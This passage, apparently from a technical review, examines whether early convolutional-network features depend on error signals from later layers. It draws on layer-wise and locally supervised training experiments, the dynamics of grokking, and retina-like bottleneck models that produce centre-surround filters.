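To test the idea on real images, Dandi and colleagues turned it into a procedure called BackLoFi. It starts with a network built by forward Neural LoFi and works down from the top layer. At each layer, it finds the strongest pairs in the cross-layer matrix, adds the early patterns from those pairs to the layer's weights, and adds matching connections to the layer above. Over a few passes, BackLoFi replaced about half of the directions that forward Neural LoFi had chosen.

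BackLoFi beat the forward procedure at every training-set size when both were used to sort CIFAR-10 images into animals and vehicles with networks of equal width. This held for a fully connected network and a convolutional one. In the convolutional network, BackLoFi with 5,000 images came within 0.15 percentage points of the forward procedure with 50,000.

With up to 5,000 training images, BackLoFi roughly matched ordinary gradient descent on the fully connected network and did better on the convolutional network, by two points at 500 images. Gradient descent did better on the largest training sets, where BackLoFi closed about half of the gap between the forward procedure and joint training. The full signal from the layers above worked little better than an approximation that kept only a few numbers per image.

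These results suggest that a small amount of information from later layers accounts for much of the advantage of joint training, at least on this two-way task with limited data. The researchers chose each method's settings by its test error, so the reported accuracies are probably somewhat too high. BackLoFi revises every layer below the top one, so the accuracies don't show how much of the gain comes from the first layer.

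### When the error signal starts to carry information

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, asks when the error signal reaching a hidden layer first carries information about the task. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. Tian divides training into three stages and proves results about each for a network with one hidden layer.

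In the first stage, the hidden layer barely changes. The output weights start as small random numbers of size α, so the first error signals are noise. The output layer then begins to learn from the hidden neurons' random responses. After a short training time *t*, the signal to the hidden layer is approximately

t · Ỹ Ỹᵀ F̃ + noise of size α

where *F̃* holds the hidden neurons' activations, *Ỹ* holds the labels, and both have had their averages subtracted. If all classes are equally common, this formula has a simple meaning. For each example, a neuron's signal is its total activation, relative to its average, over all the training examples with the same label. A neuron that happens to respond more than usual to cats therefore gets a signal to respond more to every cat. This information dominates the noise once *t* is well above α.

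The signal later fades because the output error shrinks as the output layer fits the training examples. Weight decay prevents a perfect fit, so a signal of the same form remains, roughly proportional to the strength of the weight decay.

Tian tested this on addition modulo 71, where the network must give the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by 71. The network had 2,048 hidden neurons and trained on 40% of the 5,041 possible pairs. It grokked with a small weight decay but not without it. The output weights changed sharply first, and the hidden weights followed. Other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay at a high initial learning rate, which Tian attributes to the early signal being strong enough in that case. Starting the output weights at zero, which removes the initial noise, made the features form faster.

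In the second stage, each hidden neuron learns separately, because its signal depends only on its own activity and the labels. Its weights *w* climb towards a peak of

E(w) = ½ ‖Ỹᵀ σ(Xw)‖²

where *X* holds the inputs. This function measures how strongly the neuron's activity is related to the labels. For modular addition with quadratic activations, Tian proves that each peak is a wave with a single frequency (for an odd modulus such as 71). The data, labels and activation function determine the possible features, and a neuron's starting weights influence which one it learns. The output layer passes the labels down, but it adds no separate requirement for a wave.

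In the third stage, the neurons begin to affect one another, and those with similar activity push each other apart. Once the layer has learned some of the features the task requires, the error signal changes so that only the missing features remain as peaks. Allen-Zhu and Li's correction works similarly, since the error no longer includes what the network already accounts for. In Tian's network, though, other neurons in the same layer account for that part.

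Tian's results about specific features cover only arithmetic tasks of this kind. For deeper networks, Tian sketches how learning proceeds and leaves the detailed analysis of the third stage to future work. In this sketch, the error signal passes down through layers that are still random. These layers reweight the examples haphazardly but preserve some information about the labels. The lowest layer learns first because it receives the actual data, and the layers above follow in order. Shortcut connections help by giving the lowest layer a cleaner signal from the output.

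Tian makes the doubtful assumption that the middle layers can't learn while the layers below them are random, because their input is noise. In the first stage of the sketch, the output layer learns from random features, and it is unclear why a middle layer couldn't do the same. If the layers do learn in the order Tian describes, the first features start to form while most of the layers above are still random. Those layers could not have determined which features formed at the start, though they could improve them later.

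## Experiments that train early layers without a signal from later layers

The most direct way to test whether early layers depend on later ones is to cut the error signal from the later layers while keeping the images, labels and early architecture the same. Any change in the early layers must then come from the missing signal or from whatever replaces it.

### What replaces the signal

A layer with no error signal would keep its random starting weights, so researchers usually replace the signal from later layers with a local loss. *MAN++* (2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which researchers divide the network into blocks and attach a small auxiliary classifier to each one. If block *j* turns its input *xⱼ* into *xⱼ₊₁*, its classifier predicts the label from *xⱼ₊₁*. The error in that prediction changes the weights of the block and its classifier but does not reach earlier blocks.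 The blocks can learn at the same time or one after another, and researchers usually discard the classifiers after training.

Training with a local loss does not fully separate early layers from the influence of the objective or of later layers. A local loss is itself an objective, usually with the same labels as the main one, so classification might still influence an edge filter that forms under it. The auxiliary classifier is also a small set of later layers. If it contains two convolutional layers, the block below learns from a signal that has passed through two other layers that are also being trained. Most of these studies also report the accuracy of the finished network but little about what its early filters detect.

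### Training AlexNet's first layer before the others

Allen-Zhu and Li published experiments on small photographs from the CIFAR datasets alongside their theorem on backward feature correction. In one, they connected all five convolutional layers of an AlexNet directly to the output and kept the weights of those connections fixed. They trained only the first layer for 80 epochs (passes through the training images), leaving the other four at their random starting weights. They then trained all five together for 120 epochs.

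During the first stage, the first layer's filters picked up some meaningful structure and then almost stopped changing. They improved again once the other layers began to learn. The learning rate was constant, so it can't explain the second improvement.

But in the first stage, the error signal still reached the first layer through its direct connection to the output and through the four random layers, which had not learned anything yet. The result therefore fits the theory that a signal passed back through random weights is enough for a layer below to start learning a feature. It also suggests that trained later layers can refine the feature, although Allen-Zhu and Li judged the improvement from pictures of the filters and gave no numerical measure of it.

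### Freezing each layer before adding the next

A stricter comparison in the same paper used VGG networks and wide ResNets, which are ResNets with extra filters in each layer. Allen-Zhu and Li built each network in phases. In every phase they added a layer (for the ResNets, a block of two convolutional layers), put a new linear classifier on top and trained for 120 epochs. In the layer-wise version they trained only the new layer and the classifier, while in the joint version they also trained all the layers added earlier. Both versions had the same kind of classifier, so the classifier can't explain a difference between them.

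Layer-wise and joint training are identical in the first phase, but joint training was already more accurate in the second. The two differ in that phase only in whether the first layer can still change, so a two-layer network gains accuracy by adjusting its first layer while the second learns. With moderately wide layers of 64 filters, the layer-wise networks stopped improving after the third layer. Allen-Zhu and Li chose the architectures to suit layer-wise training, which makes the gap more convincing.

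Another of their experiments shows which layers cause the loss. They trained the first few layers of a wide ResNet with 34 layers on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, with all the deeper layers set to zero. They then froze some of the trained layers and trained the rest of the full network.

| Layers trained in the first stage | Accuracy with layer 1 frozen | Accuracy with layers 1–3 frozen |
|---|---|---|
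| 1 | 79.4% | – |
| 3 | 79.6% | 72.9% |
| 5 | 79.9% | 77.5% |
| 7 | 80.0% | 78.1% |
| 9 | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| 11 | – | 78.4% |

Networks in which every layer could change classified between 79.0% and 79.9% of images correctly. A full network built on a first layer trained alone did about as well, although a network with only that layer reached 16.0%. By contrast, when the first three layers trained without deeper layers, the full network reached only 72.9%. Adding two more layers in the first stage recovered most of the loss.

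Allen-Zhu and Li don't report how well a full network does on a frozen, random first layer. Zhang and colleagues' ResNet did nearly as well with many of its blocks frozen at random weights, so the later layers may work with almost any reasonable first layer. If so, the 79.4% result is weak evidence of this one's quality.

### How far joint training moves the lower weights

Allen-Zhu and Li also compared layers' weights after training without the deeper layers to their weights after joint training. The average correlation was 0.927 when the first stage included only the first layer, and between 0.948 and 0.968 when it included more layers. A correlation of 0.927 corresponds to rotating a neuron's weight vector by about 22 degrees. The correlation between the first layer's trained weights and random starting weights was only 0.131.

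According to the paper's appendix, the joint runs included a penalty that kept the lower weights close to those from the first stage. The high correlations therefore show that good weights exist near the separately trained ones, but not that ordinary joint training would reach them. Some such penalty may be necessary for the comparison, because two runs that start from different random weights can learn similar filters in a different order.

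A small change in the weights can also have a large effect. For the first three layers, the correlation was 0.956, yet freezing them before correction made the full network perform seven percentage points worse.

### Layer-wise training on ImageNet

Layer-wise training works much better when the auxiliary classifier is deeper. Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018), in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, trained eight-layer networks one layer at a time. Their simplest auxiliary classifier averaged a layer's responses over each quarter of the image and applied a linear classifier to the result. The deeper versions first passed the responses through one or two extra convolutional layers. After training each layer, they discarded its auxiliary classifier, except at the top layer.

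| Network and training | Extra convolutional layers in the auxiliary classifier | Correct first guesses on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer network, layer-wise | 0 | 58.1% |
| Eight-layer network, layer-wise | 1 | 65.7% |
| Eight-layer network, layer-wise | 2 | 69.7% |
| VGG-11, layer-wise | 2 | 67.6% |
| VGG-11, joint | – | 67.9% |
| AlexNet, joint | – | 56.5% |

Even the simplest version of layer-wise training beat AlexNet. With two extra layers, layer-wise training came within 0.3 percentage points of joint training on the same VGG-11 architecture. Much deeper networks trained jointly did better, and Belilovsky and colleagues list ResNet-152 at 78.3% accuracy.

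The auxiliary classifiers differed in more than depth. The simplest version used twice as many filters in the first layer and no batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity during training. The extra filters should have helped, so they can't explain its worse results, but the lack of batch normalisation may explain part of the gap. The eight-layer networks also shrank the image by rearranging its pixels into separate channels. Belilovsky and colleagues chose this over pooling because pooling discards information.

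One experiment on CIFAR-10 measured how well a new linear classifier could separate the classes after each layer. When the layers were trained with the simplest auxiliary classifier, accuracy rose fastest in the early layers but levelled off sooner. With deeper auxiliary classifiers, it rose more slowly and ended higher. Training an early layer to make the classes easier to separate therefore does not always lead to higher accuracy in later layers.

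Allen-Zhu and Li don't count this as layer-wise training, because the auxiliary classifiers contain several layers that learn together. On that reading, the ImageNet results support their view that early layers benefit when other layers above them also learn.

However, the results count against a stronger version of the explanation from later use, in which a good early feature has to form under the same layers that use it in the finished network. Belilovsky and colleagues discarded the layers that had helped to shape each feature, and different layers then learned to use it. A good early feature may still need some learned layers above it while it forms.

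### How local supervision discards information

In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) investigated why greedy training performs worse than joint training. They divided a 32-layer ResNet into equal modules and trained each one on CIFAR-10 with its own linear classifier. Test error was 7.37% with ordinary joint training, 10.30% with two modules and 24.59% with sixteen.

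After the first module or two, a linear classifier did far better on the greedy network's features than on the joint network's. But later modules improved the greedy network's features very little, while the joint network's features kept improving and eventually became better.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the early modules had discarded something. They estimated the mutual information between a layer's activity *h* and the label *y*,

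I(h, y) = H(y) − H(y|h)

where *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activity and *H*(*y*|*h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. They couldn't compute the second term exactly, so they trained a convolutional network to predict the label from *h* and based the estimate on its performance. To estimate how much *h* retained about the image *x*, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the image from *h*. A lower reconstruction error means that more of the image has survived.

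In the joint network, information about the image fell gradually from layer to layer, while information about the label stayed constant. In the greedy networks, both fell sharply within the first few modules. These estimates depend on the probe used, and a stronger one might have recovered more. But the greedy networks' poor final accuracy suggests that their later layers couldn't recover more either.

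For example, suppose an image contains three cues, *a*, *b* and *c*, each worth +1 or −1, and the label is always *b* × *c*. Neither *b* nor *c* predicts the label alone, but *a* matches it 80% of the time. A linear classifier can use *a* but gets nothing from *b* and *c*, even together. If the first module has room for only two cues, its local loss will be lowest when one of them is *a*. Later layers then can't do better than 80%, although they could be right every time if they received *b* and *c*. An auxiliary classifier with a hidden layer could multiply *b* and *c* itself, so the local loss would be lowest when the first module kept both. This may be why the deeper classifiers helped so much on ImageNet.

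Wang and colleagues' remedy, which they call InfoPro, was to add a penalty for losing information about the image. Each module except the last minimises

λ₁ · (error in reconstructing the image) + λ₂ · (error in predicting the label)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. A small decoder supplies the first term and an auxiliary network with one convolutional layer the second. A version of the second term that compares images of the same class with images of other classes usually worked best on CIFAR-10. The table also includes a rival method, decoupled greedy learning, to which they gave the same auxiliary networks but no reconstruction term.

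| Test error on CIFAR-10 | 2 modules | 4 modules | 8 modules | 16 modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, linear classifier | 10.30% | 16.07% | 21.19% | 24.59% |
| Decoupled greedy learning | 8.69% | 11.48% | 14.17% | 16.21% |
| InfoPro | 7.76% | 8.58% | 11.13% | 12.75% |

The added computation explains little of InfoPro's gain. When Wang and colleagues deepened a greedily trained 110-layer ResNet to match InfoPro's computation, its error with sixteen modules fell only from 18.92% to 17.35%, compared with 9.90% for InfoPro.

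With eight modules, either keeping information or using a better auxiliary network lowered the error from 21.19% to about 14% or 16%, depending on the change, and doing both lowered it to 11.13%. The first module also did best when the label term had a small weight. This fits the diagnosis, because a small weight puts less pressure on the early layers to classify immediately.

InfoPro still left a gap of more than five percentage points with sixteen modules. One likely reason is that the reconstruction term treats all information about the image alike, including details no classifier would need. A narrow layer can't keep all of this information, and only a signal from later layers could indicate which details will matter.

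On ImageNet, a 101-layer ResNet trained with InfoPro had a slightly lower error than one trained jointly (21.85% against 22.03%). But the InfoPro network had only two modules, so its first layer still received a signal from all the other layers in its module. The result is therefore very little evidence about a first layer trained alone.

### Local losses without labels

Another way to stop a layer from discarding what the labels don't yet require is to leave the labels out. Su (2024), in *HPFF*, describes several such methods as attempts to keep features from getting lost between modules. The best known is Greedy InfoMax, in which, as *The Price of Locality* (2026) explains, each isolated module learns to predict its own representation of one image patch from that of another. For each prediction *p*, the loss is essentially

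−log [e^s(p, z) / Σⱼ e^s(p, zⱼ)]

where *s* is a similarity score, *z* is the module's representation of the correct patch, and the sum runs over that patch and a set of wrong ones. The loss is low when the prediction resembles the correct patch much more than the others. A module can't achieve this by keeping only what separates cats from dogs, because it has to tell patches from many images apart.

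These methods come close to joint training with the same kind of objective. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) describes Greedy InfoMax and a related method, LoCo, as competitive with joint training. A third method, which trains blocks with the Barlow Twins loss, was only slightly worse. LoCo is weaker evidence on whether early layers need a signal from later ones, because its blocks overlap and some layers receive a signal from the block above. The same paper proposes that widening a network helps greedy training more than joint training. This would be expected if greedy layers fail because they discard too much information, since a wider layer can keep more.

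### Recent claims to match joint training

*Momentum Auxiliary Network for Supervised Local Learning* (2024) still described a significant gap between joint training and earlier local losses, including InfoPro. Several papers have since claimed to close this gap, but each changes something besides the error signal.

Lyu, Wu and Du (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition*, report accuracy comparable to joint training for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Each layer in their method minimises

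β · H(z) + (error in predicting the label)

where *H*(*z*) is the entropy of the layer's activity, a measure of how much information it carries. This is nearly the opposite of InfoPro, because it penalises a layer for keeping information. Lyu and colleagues argue that local losses leave too much redundant detail in each layer, whereas Wang and colleagues found that they leave too little that is useful. Both could be true of the same layer. But the two methods disagree about information that the local classifier can't use yet, and on that point Wang and colleagues have the more direct evidence, because they measured what the greedy layers had lost.

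*Eigen Neural Network* (2025) claims that block-by-block training beats standard joint training on nearly every benchmark tested, including ImageNet. But the method also represents the weights in a different form, which could explain its advantage over a standard network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the signal from later layers.

The auxiliary network also matters in *Toward On-Chip Training of Spiking Neural Networks for Dense Event-Based Vision* (2026), where a network whose neurons communicate in brief pulses estimates how each point in a scene moves. Block-wise training gave an average error of 1.197 pixels, compared with 1.250 for joint training of the same main network. When the researchers froze the auxiliary networks at random weights, the error was almost four times that of joint training, and the network predicted nearly the same motion everywhere. The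 successful version also had more detailed local targets, so learned auxiliary weights may not explain the whole difference. Still, a signal through random layers was not enough to train a working network here, although it was enough for AlexNet's first filters to start forming.

When early layers get only a partial signal from later layers, results tend to fall between those of full backpropagation and fully greedy training. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the best validation loss was 3.62 with full backpropagation, 3.66 with overlapping blocks, 3.73 with two separate blocks, and 3.76 with fully greedy updates.

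### Simple filters and lost information

Only a few of these experiments provide evidence that simple filters can form without the later layers, since most of them measured accuracy. AlexNet's first layer developed some structure below layers that had learned nothing, and Neural LoFi found edge-like filters with no error signal from above. In the frozen ResNet experiment, a first layer trained without the deeper layers supported a full network, though a random first layer might have done so too. Simple filters in the first layer therefore seem unlikely to depend on the main later layers.

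Dependence on a signal from later layers is more plausible a layer or two higher. Training three ResNet layers without the deeper ones lowered the full network's accuracy by seven points, and networks with greedily trained modules lost information about the label within the first few modules. Researchers have recovered much of this loss by using deeper auxiliary classifiers or by also training the layers to preserve the image. Early layers therefore seem to need some pressure to keep information that isn't useful yet, and later layers are one of several sources of that pressure.

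## Experiments that change the size and depth of the later layers

A local loss changes two things at once, because it removes the signal from the later layers and adds a different one. Researchers can instead keep joint training and change only the later layers. If an early feature forms because later layers need it, adding or removing later layers should change the early features, even when the images, the labels and the early layers' design stay the same.

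### A model retina with an adjustable network above it

*A unified theory of early visual representations from retina to cortex* (Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues, 2019) reports such an experiment, which was designed to explain a difference between the eye and the brain. The cells that carry signals out of the retina typically have centre-surround receptive fields, so light in a small spot excites them and light around it inhibits them, or the reverse. Most cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive these signals, each respond to edges at a particular angle. Image networks usually learn edge filters without a centre-surround stage before them.

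In their networks, the first two convolutional layers represent the retina and the layers above represent the visual areas of the brain. The first layer has 32 channels, where a channel is the output of one filter across the whole image. The second layer, the retina's output, has 32 channels in the control networks and 4, 2 or 1 in the others. This narrowing represents the optic nerve, which can hold only a limited number of fibres. The retina layers are followed by zero to four more convolutional layers of 32 channels each, a fully connected layer of 1,024 neurons, and ten outputs. Every filter covers 9 by 9 positions.

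Lindsey and colleagues trained these networks to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images. For each design, they trained ten networks from different random initial weights. Accuracy rose with the number of channels at the retina's output and with the number of later layers, so both limited what the networks could do.

A second-layer neuron's weights apply to first-layer activity, so they don't directly show which pixels excite it. The researchers therefore gave the network a blank image and used backpropagation to compute how a slight change in each pixel would change the neuron's activation. Feature visualisation follows the same gradient for hundreds of steps, but they computed it only once. This avoids the extreme activations that can make visualisations misleading, but it describes the neuron only for nearly blank images. Physiologists get an equivalent map by showing an animal faint random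 noise and averaging the patterns that make a cell fire.

### A narrow output produces centre-surround filters

With 32 channels at the retina's output, most neurons in that layer had oriented receptive fields. With 4, 2 or 1 channels, they had centre-surround receptive fields, and most neurons in the next layer had oriented ones. The first layer had no clear structure, unlike AlexNet's first layer.

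To measure this, Lindsey and colleagues tested each receptive field with bars of different widths, angles and positions. They divided its strongest response at its best angle by its strongest response at the perpendicular angle. A round filter would score 1. Random noise scores almost 2, because the calculation uses whichever angle happens to work best. The figures below, given with 95% confidence intervals, are for networks with one channel at the retina's output and two later convolutional layers.

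| Receptive fields | Best angle ÷ perpendicular angle |
|---|---|
| Retina's output | 1.56 ± 0.22 |
| First later layer | 3.05 ± 0.30 |
| Second later layer | 2.57 ± 0.27 |
| Random noise, for comparison | 1.97 ± 0.08 |

A round filter suits a single channel because it responds to both vertical and horizontal edges, which the next layer can then tell apart. For example, a 3 by 3 filter with a weight of 8 in the centre and −1 in the eight surrounding positions gives 0 on a uniform area. At a straight edge between black (0) and white (1), it gives 8 − 5 = 3 on the white side and −3 on the black side, which rectification turns into 0. These values are the same for vertical and horizontal edges. A neuron in the next layer can detect vertical edges by adding three responses down one column and subtracting the three beside them. The result is 9 − 0 = 9 for a vertical edge between the columns and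 0 for a horizontal edge, which affects both columns equally. If the single channel had a vertical-edge filter instead, it would not respond to a long horizontal edge, and no later layer could recover that edge.

In the trained networks, oriented neurons took input mainly from centre-surround neurons lined up along their preferred edge. The weights were positive or negative depending on whether the two neurons had the same preference for light or dark in the same place. This is much like the arrangement that the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had proposed for the cortex.

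When Lindsey and colleagues put two narrow layers in a row, both developed centre-surround filters, and edge filters appeared only in the wide layer after them. The change to edge filters therefore seems to depend on the network becoming wider again. Adding local normalisation, which scales each neuron's activity by that of its neighbours, made no qualitative difference.

A narrow layer limits both the number of neurons and the number of different filters. To separate these effects, the researchers removed weight sharing from the retina, so that each neuron could learn its own filter while the total number of neurons stayed small. Centre-surround filters still formed, with one group preferring a light spot and the other a dark spot. This network had too many weights to train from scratch, so the researchers first trained a control network and then replaced its first two layers. The later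 layers had therefore learned to work with a wide retina that detected edges, yet the new, narrow retina still developed centre-surround filters.

The shape of the filters hardly depended on the number of later layers, except in the design with no later convolutional layers, where the shapes varied from run to run and were hard to interpret.

### Narrowing the error signal instead

A narrow layer also restricts the gradient, which has to pass back through the same few channels to reach the first layer. The experiment therefore changes both the information the retina can pass forward and the training signal it can receive.

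Hanut and Kadmon (2025), in *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback*, found a way to separate the two. They sent the error signal down through a separate set of backward weights instead of the forward ones,

B = QP

where *P* compresses the error into *r* numbers and *Q* spreads those numbers over the neurons of the layer below. The forward layers can then stay wide while the error signal has only *r* dimensions. With random, fixed *P* and *Q*, a linear network could settle on a wrong solution because the compressed signal might miss important parts of the error. When *P* and *Q* also learned, networks could match ordinary backpropagation with *r* close to the number of dimensions in the task, far below the number of neurons.

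In a simplified model of the early visual system, Hanut and Kadmon found that the receptive fields depended on *r*, the width of the error signal. This supports the production claim, because changing *r* changes the error signal without changing how much the early layer can pass to later layers. Part of Lindsey and colleagues' bottleneck effect could therefore come from the narrower error signal.

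### Deeper later layers produce a more linear early code

Lindsey and colleagues' second main result concerns how much processing the retina does. They measured this in three ways, all at the retina's output after training.

- For linearity, they fitted a weighted sum of pixels to each neuron's responses on 8,000 images. They then correlated its predictions with the real responses on 2,000 others.
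- For information about the image, they fitted a linear decoder that reconstructs the image from the retina's output, and measured how much of the variation in held-out images it recovered.
- For class separation, they trained a linear classifier on each pair of classes, such as trucks and frogs, and averaged the accuracy on held-out images.

When the retina's output was narrow, adding later layers made its responses more linear. It also made images easier to reconstruct from that output, but their classes harder to separate. With one output channel and the deepest later network, a linear model explained about 90% of the variance in the retina's responses.

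Lindsey and colleagues explain this as a trade-off, since a narrow layer can't both transmit the whole image and extract complicated features from it. When there are many layers above, they can do the extraction, so the network does best if the retina transmits as much as possible. With few layers above, the retina has to begin the classification itself. The same trade-off appeared within single networks. In ten networks with four channels at the retina's output and four later convolutional layers, the more linear channels tended to separate the classes less well.

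The early modules in Wang and colleagues' greedily trained networks lost information about the image in a similar way. Lindsey and colleagues never cut the error signal in their networks, so a short path to the output can have a similar effect without a local loss.

A nearly linear retina still helps the layers above it separate the classes. In the deepest networks, the first layer after the retina separated them almost as well as the second layer of a later network that had no retina. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the trained retina with its best linear approximation, froze it and retrained the layers above, most of the benefit remained. They concluded that the retina's main contribution was whitening, which evens out differences between coarse and fine detail and which Chowers and Weiss derived from the statistics of images. Whitening occurred at every depth, so it may depend more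 on the images than on the later layers.

The trend with depth is less clear in networks without a bottleneck, the more common kind. With 32 channels at the output, linearity was highest with one later convolutional layer and lower with more layers. Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026), in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, summarise the trend with depth the wrong way round, as general-purpose filters in shallow networks and specialised ones in deep networks.

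### The first layer of LeNet at four depths

In *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*, Slapik (2025) tested the effect of depth without a deliberate bottleneck. He used versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, with rectification in place of its original activation function. Each version began with the same convolutional layer of six filters, each covering 5 by 5 pixels in three colours. The two-layer version connected this layer to the ten outputs. The three-layer version added a second convolutional layer, and the four- and five-layer versions also added fully connected layers. Slapik trained ten networks of each depth on colour CIFAR-10 images. The shallow networks reached about 55% accuracy on new images and the deeper ones about 60%.

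He measured selectivity with the class selectivity index that Morcos and colleagues used and with kurtosis, the average of (*x* − μ)⁴ divided by σ⁴, where *x* is the filter's activation, μ its mean and σ its standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a filter responds strongly to a few images and weakly to the rest, whatever their labels. For both measures, he used the filter's highest activation across all positions in each image.

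For each network as a whole, Slapik trained two decoders to predict the class from the first layer's activity. One was linear. The other, *k*-nearest neighbours, finds the ten training images with the most similar activity and takes the commonest label among them. He also measured the dimensionality of the activity with the participation ratio,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one independent direction. Four directions with equal variances give a ratio of 4. If one variance is 97 and the other three are 1, the ratio is 10,000 / 9,412, or about 1.06, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

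In the table, the test statistic *F* compares the variation between depths with the variation within each depth, and *t* compares the two-layer networks with one deeper version. A positive *t* means the two-layer networks scored higher.

| First-layer measure | *F*, all depths | *t*, 2 against 3 layers | *t*, 2 against 4 | *t*, 2 against 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis | 21.34 | 5.13 | 5.93 | 6.34 |
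| Class selectivity | 4.46 | 2.19 (not significant) | 2.72 | 3.35 |
| Linear decoding accuracy | 21.10 | 5.75 | 8.63 | 6.38 |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 5.63 | −3.54 | −3.48 | −3.31 |
| Dimensionality | 14.54 | 3.77 | 4.63 | 6.37 |

The first layer of a two-layer network was more selective than that of a deeper network, had more dimensions and made the classes easier to separate with a linear decoder. Deeper networks did better with the nearest-neighbour decoder, which fits Lindsey and colleagues' finding that the early layers of deeper networks preserve more of the image. All the differences except the marked one were significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

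Most of the variation in photographs lies along a few coarse patterns, so a layer that passes the image on faithfully has a low participation ratio. This is why the layer that keeps less of the image has more dimensions by this measure, which therefore doesn't show how much a layer retains.

Selectivity depended on the number of filters and classes as well as on depth. Adding filters to the first layer raised both class selectivity and kurtosis, while adding classes lowered class selectivity but had little effect on kurtosis. The effect of filters matches Lindsey and colleagues' finding that widening the retina's output made it less linear. A layer with more filters than its general features need can apparently learn some specialised features too.

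The single-filter tests are weaker than a sample of 60 filters per depth suggests, because those filters came from only ten networks, and the six from each network trained together and so aren't independent. The decoding and dimensionality tests avoid this problem because they count each network once. All the comparisons are with the two-layer version, so they provide little evidence about whether a fifth layer changes anything that a third doesn't.

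That last point helps reconcile the two studies. Slapik's three-, four- and five-layer networks all have exactly one convolutional layer after the first, while the two-layer version has none. In Lindsey and colleagues' networks without a bottleneck, going from zero later convolutional layers to one also made the early code more linear, but adding more made it less linear. For ordinary networks, there is therefore good evidence that the first extra convolutional layer makes early features more general, but poor evidence that every further layer continues the trend.

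### Colour and spatial opponency

Harris, Mihai and Hare trained Lindsey and colleagues' architecture on colour images in *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019), and extended the work to 2,490 networks in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020). To avoid judging pictures of receptive fields by eye, they used a definition from physiology, in which a neuron is opponent if one stimulus raises its response above a baseline and another lowers it below it. Their baseline was the response to a black image. They tested spatial opponency with striped patterns of different angles, widths and positions, and colour opponency with plain images of every hue. A double opponent neuron passes both tests.

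With one channel at the retina's output, nearly all the neurons there were opponent in both ways. Most neurons in the next layer were opponent in neither way, and opponency returned in the layer after that. When the output was wide and the network deeper, the proportions were about the same in every layer. A bottleneck therefore makes the layers specialize, when they would otherwise contain a similar mixture of neurons.

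The colour code depended on both the width of the output and the depth of the network. In deep networks with a narrow output, neurons mostly contrasted the red, green and blue input channels in simple ways, most often green against magenta. Shallow networks with a wide output also had neurons that were tuned to particular hues, such as orange-red, and responded to hue in a highly nonlinear way. Similarly, in greyscale, a narrow output and a deep later network produced the most linear retina.

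Depth affected opponency more than it affected the filter shapes in the greyscale work. At every network depth, the last convolutional layer had fewer opponent neurons and the one before it had more. Adding a layer moved this pattern up by one layer. The researchers concluded in 2019 that the organisation depends more on a layer's distance from the output than on its distance from the input. If so, the retina's output layer behaves differently in the shallowest networks partly because it is the last convolutional layer there.

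Several controls help to identify the causes:

- Networks with their initial random weights had no opponent neurons, so training produced all the opponency.
- After training on images with all the hues rotated by 90 degrees, the networks' colour preferences rotated too, so the preferences follow the images.
- Randomly shuffling the red, green and blue channels of each image removed most colour opponency and left spatial opponency in place.
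- Networks trained to read house numbers, where colour matters little, had plenty of spatial opponency but much less colour opponency.

The images and the task therefore help determine which contrasts the early layers detect, while the bottleneck determines which layer detects them.

These experiments only partly confirm the centre-surround result. Centre-surround filters and oriented edge filters both count as spatially opponent, so a high proportion of opponent neurons doesn't show which kind formed. In one example network with four channels at the retina's output, three neurons looked like edge filters, and the fourth looked like a centre-surround filter but failed the opponency test. Harris and colleagues call such readings contentious because the receptive-field pictures are noisy. The test can also miss oriented neurons. If a rectified neuron already outputs zero for a black image,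 its output can't fall any lower, so it can't count as opponent however strongly it prefers one angle. This might explain why so few neurons in the layer after the bottleneck were opponent, although Lindsey and colleagues found mostly oriented filters there.

Replicating the original accuracy also took extra measures, namely a small weight decay and random shifts and flips of the training images.

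### What the later layers change

These experiments are better described as varying the depth of the later layers than their size. In Lindsey and colleagues' architecture, once there is at least one later convolutional layer, the connections into the layer of 1,024 neurons account for about 33.6 million weights, and each further convolutional layer adds only about 83,000. If Slapik's networks all keep LeNet's pooling, the two-layer version has more weights above its first layer (11,760) than the three-layer version (6,400). The early features became simpler when the later layers could process them in more steps, even where those layers had fewer weights.

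This is the best evidence so far that what later layers can do affects early features. The images, labels and early-layer design stayed the same, and the error signal always came from joint training. The result supports production in the sense that a different error signal led to a different feature. However, more capable later layers went with less specialised early features, which is evidence against the simple picture in which later layers cause early layers to learn specialised building blocks. The filters' basic shape depended mainly on how many neurons the early layer had.

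The effect of depth might instead arise because early layers in a deeper network receive a weaker or noisier training signal and learn less in a fixed number of passes, so their output stays closer to a copy of the image. Comparing them with untrained early layers on the same measures would help to rule this out. The whitening result and the centre-surround filters that formed under deep networks already count against this explanation, because both show that the early layers had learned something useful.

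Adorante and colleagues fixed the early connections in advance and varied the neurons that received them, in networks that classified spoken digits and gestures. They compared neurons that each received neighbouring sound frequencies or a single direction of motion with neurons that received the same number of inputs at random. The organised inputs gave higher accuracy, but the advantage shrank as the researchers gave each neuron more internal memory, and it disappeared for spoken digits. Early structure can therefore matter much less when the neurons receiving it are more powerful. Because the researchers imposed the structure, the experiment shows how useful it is but not how it forms.

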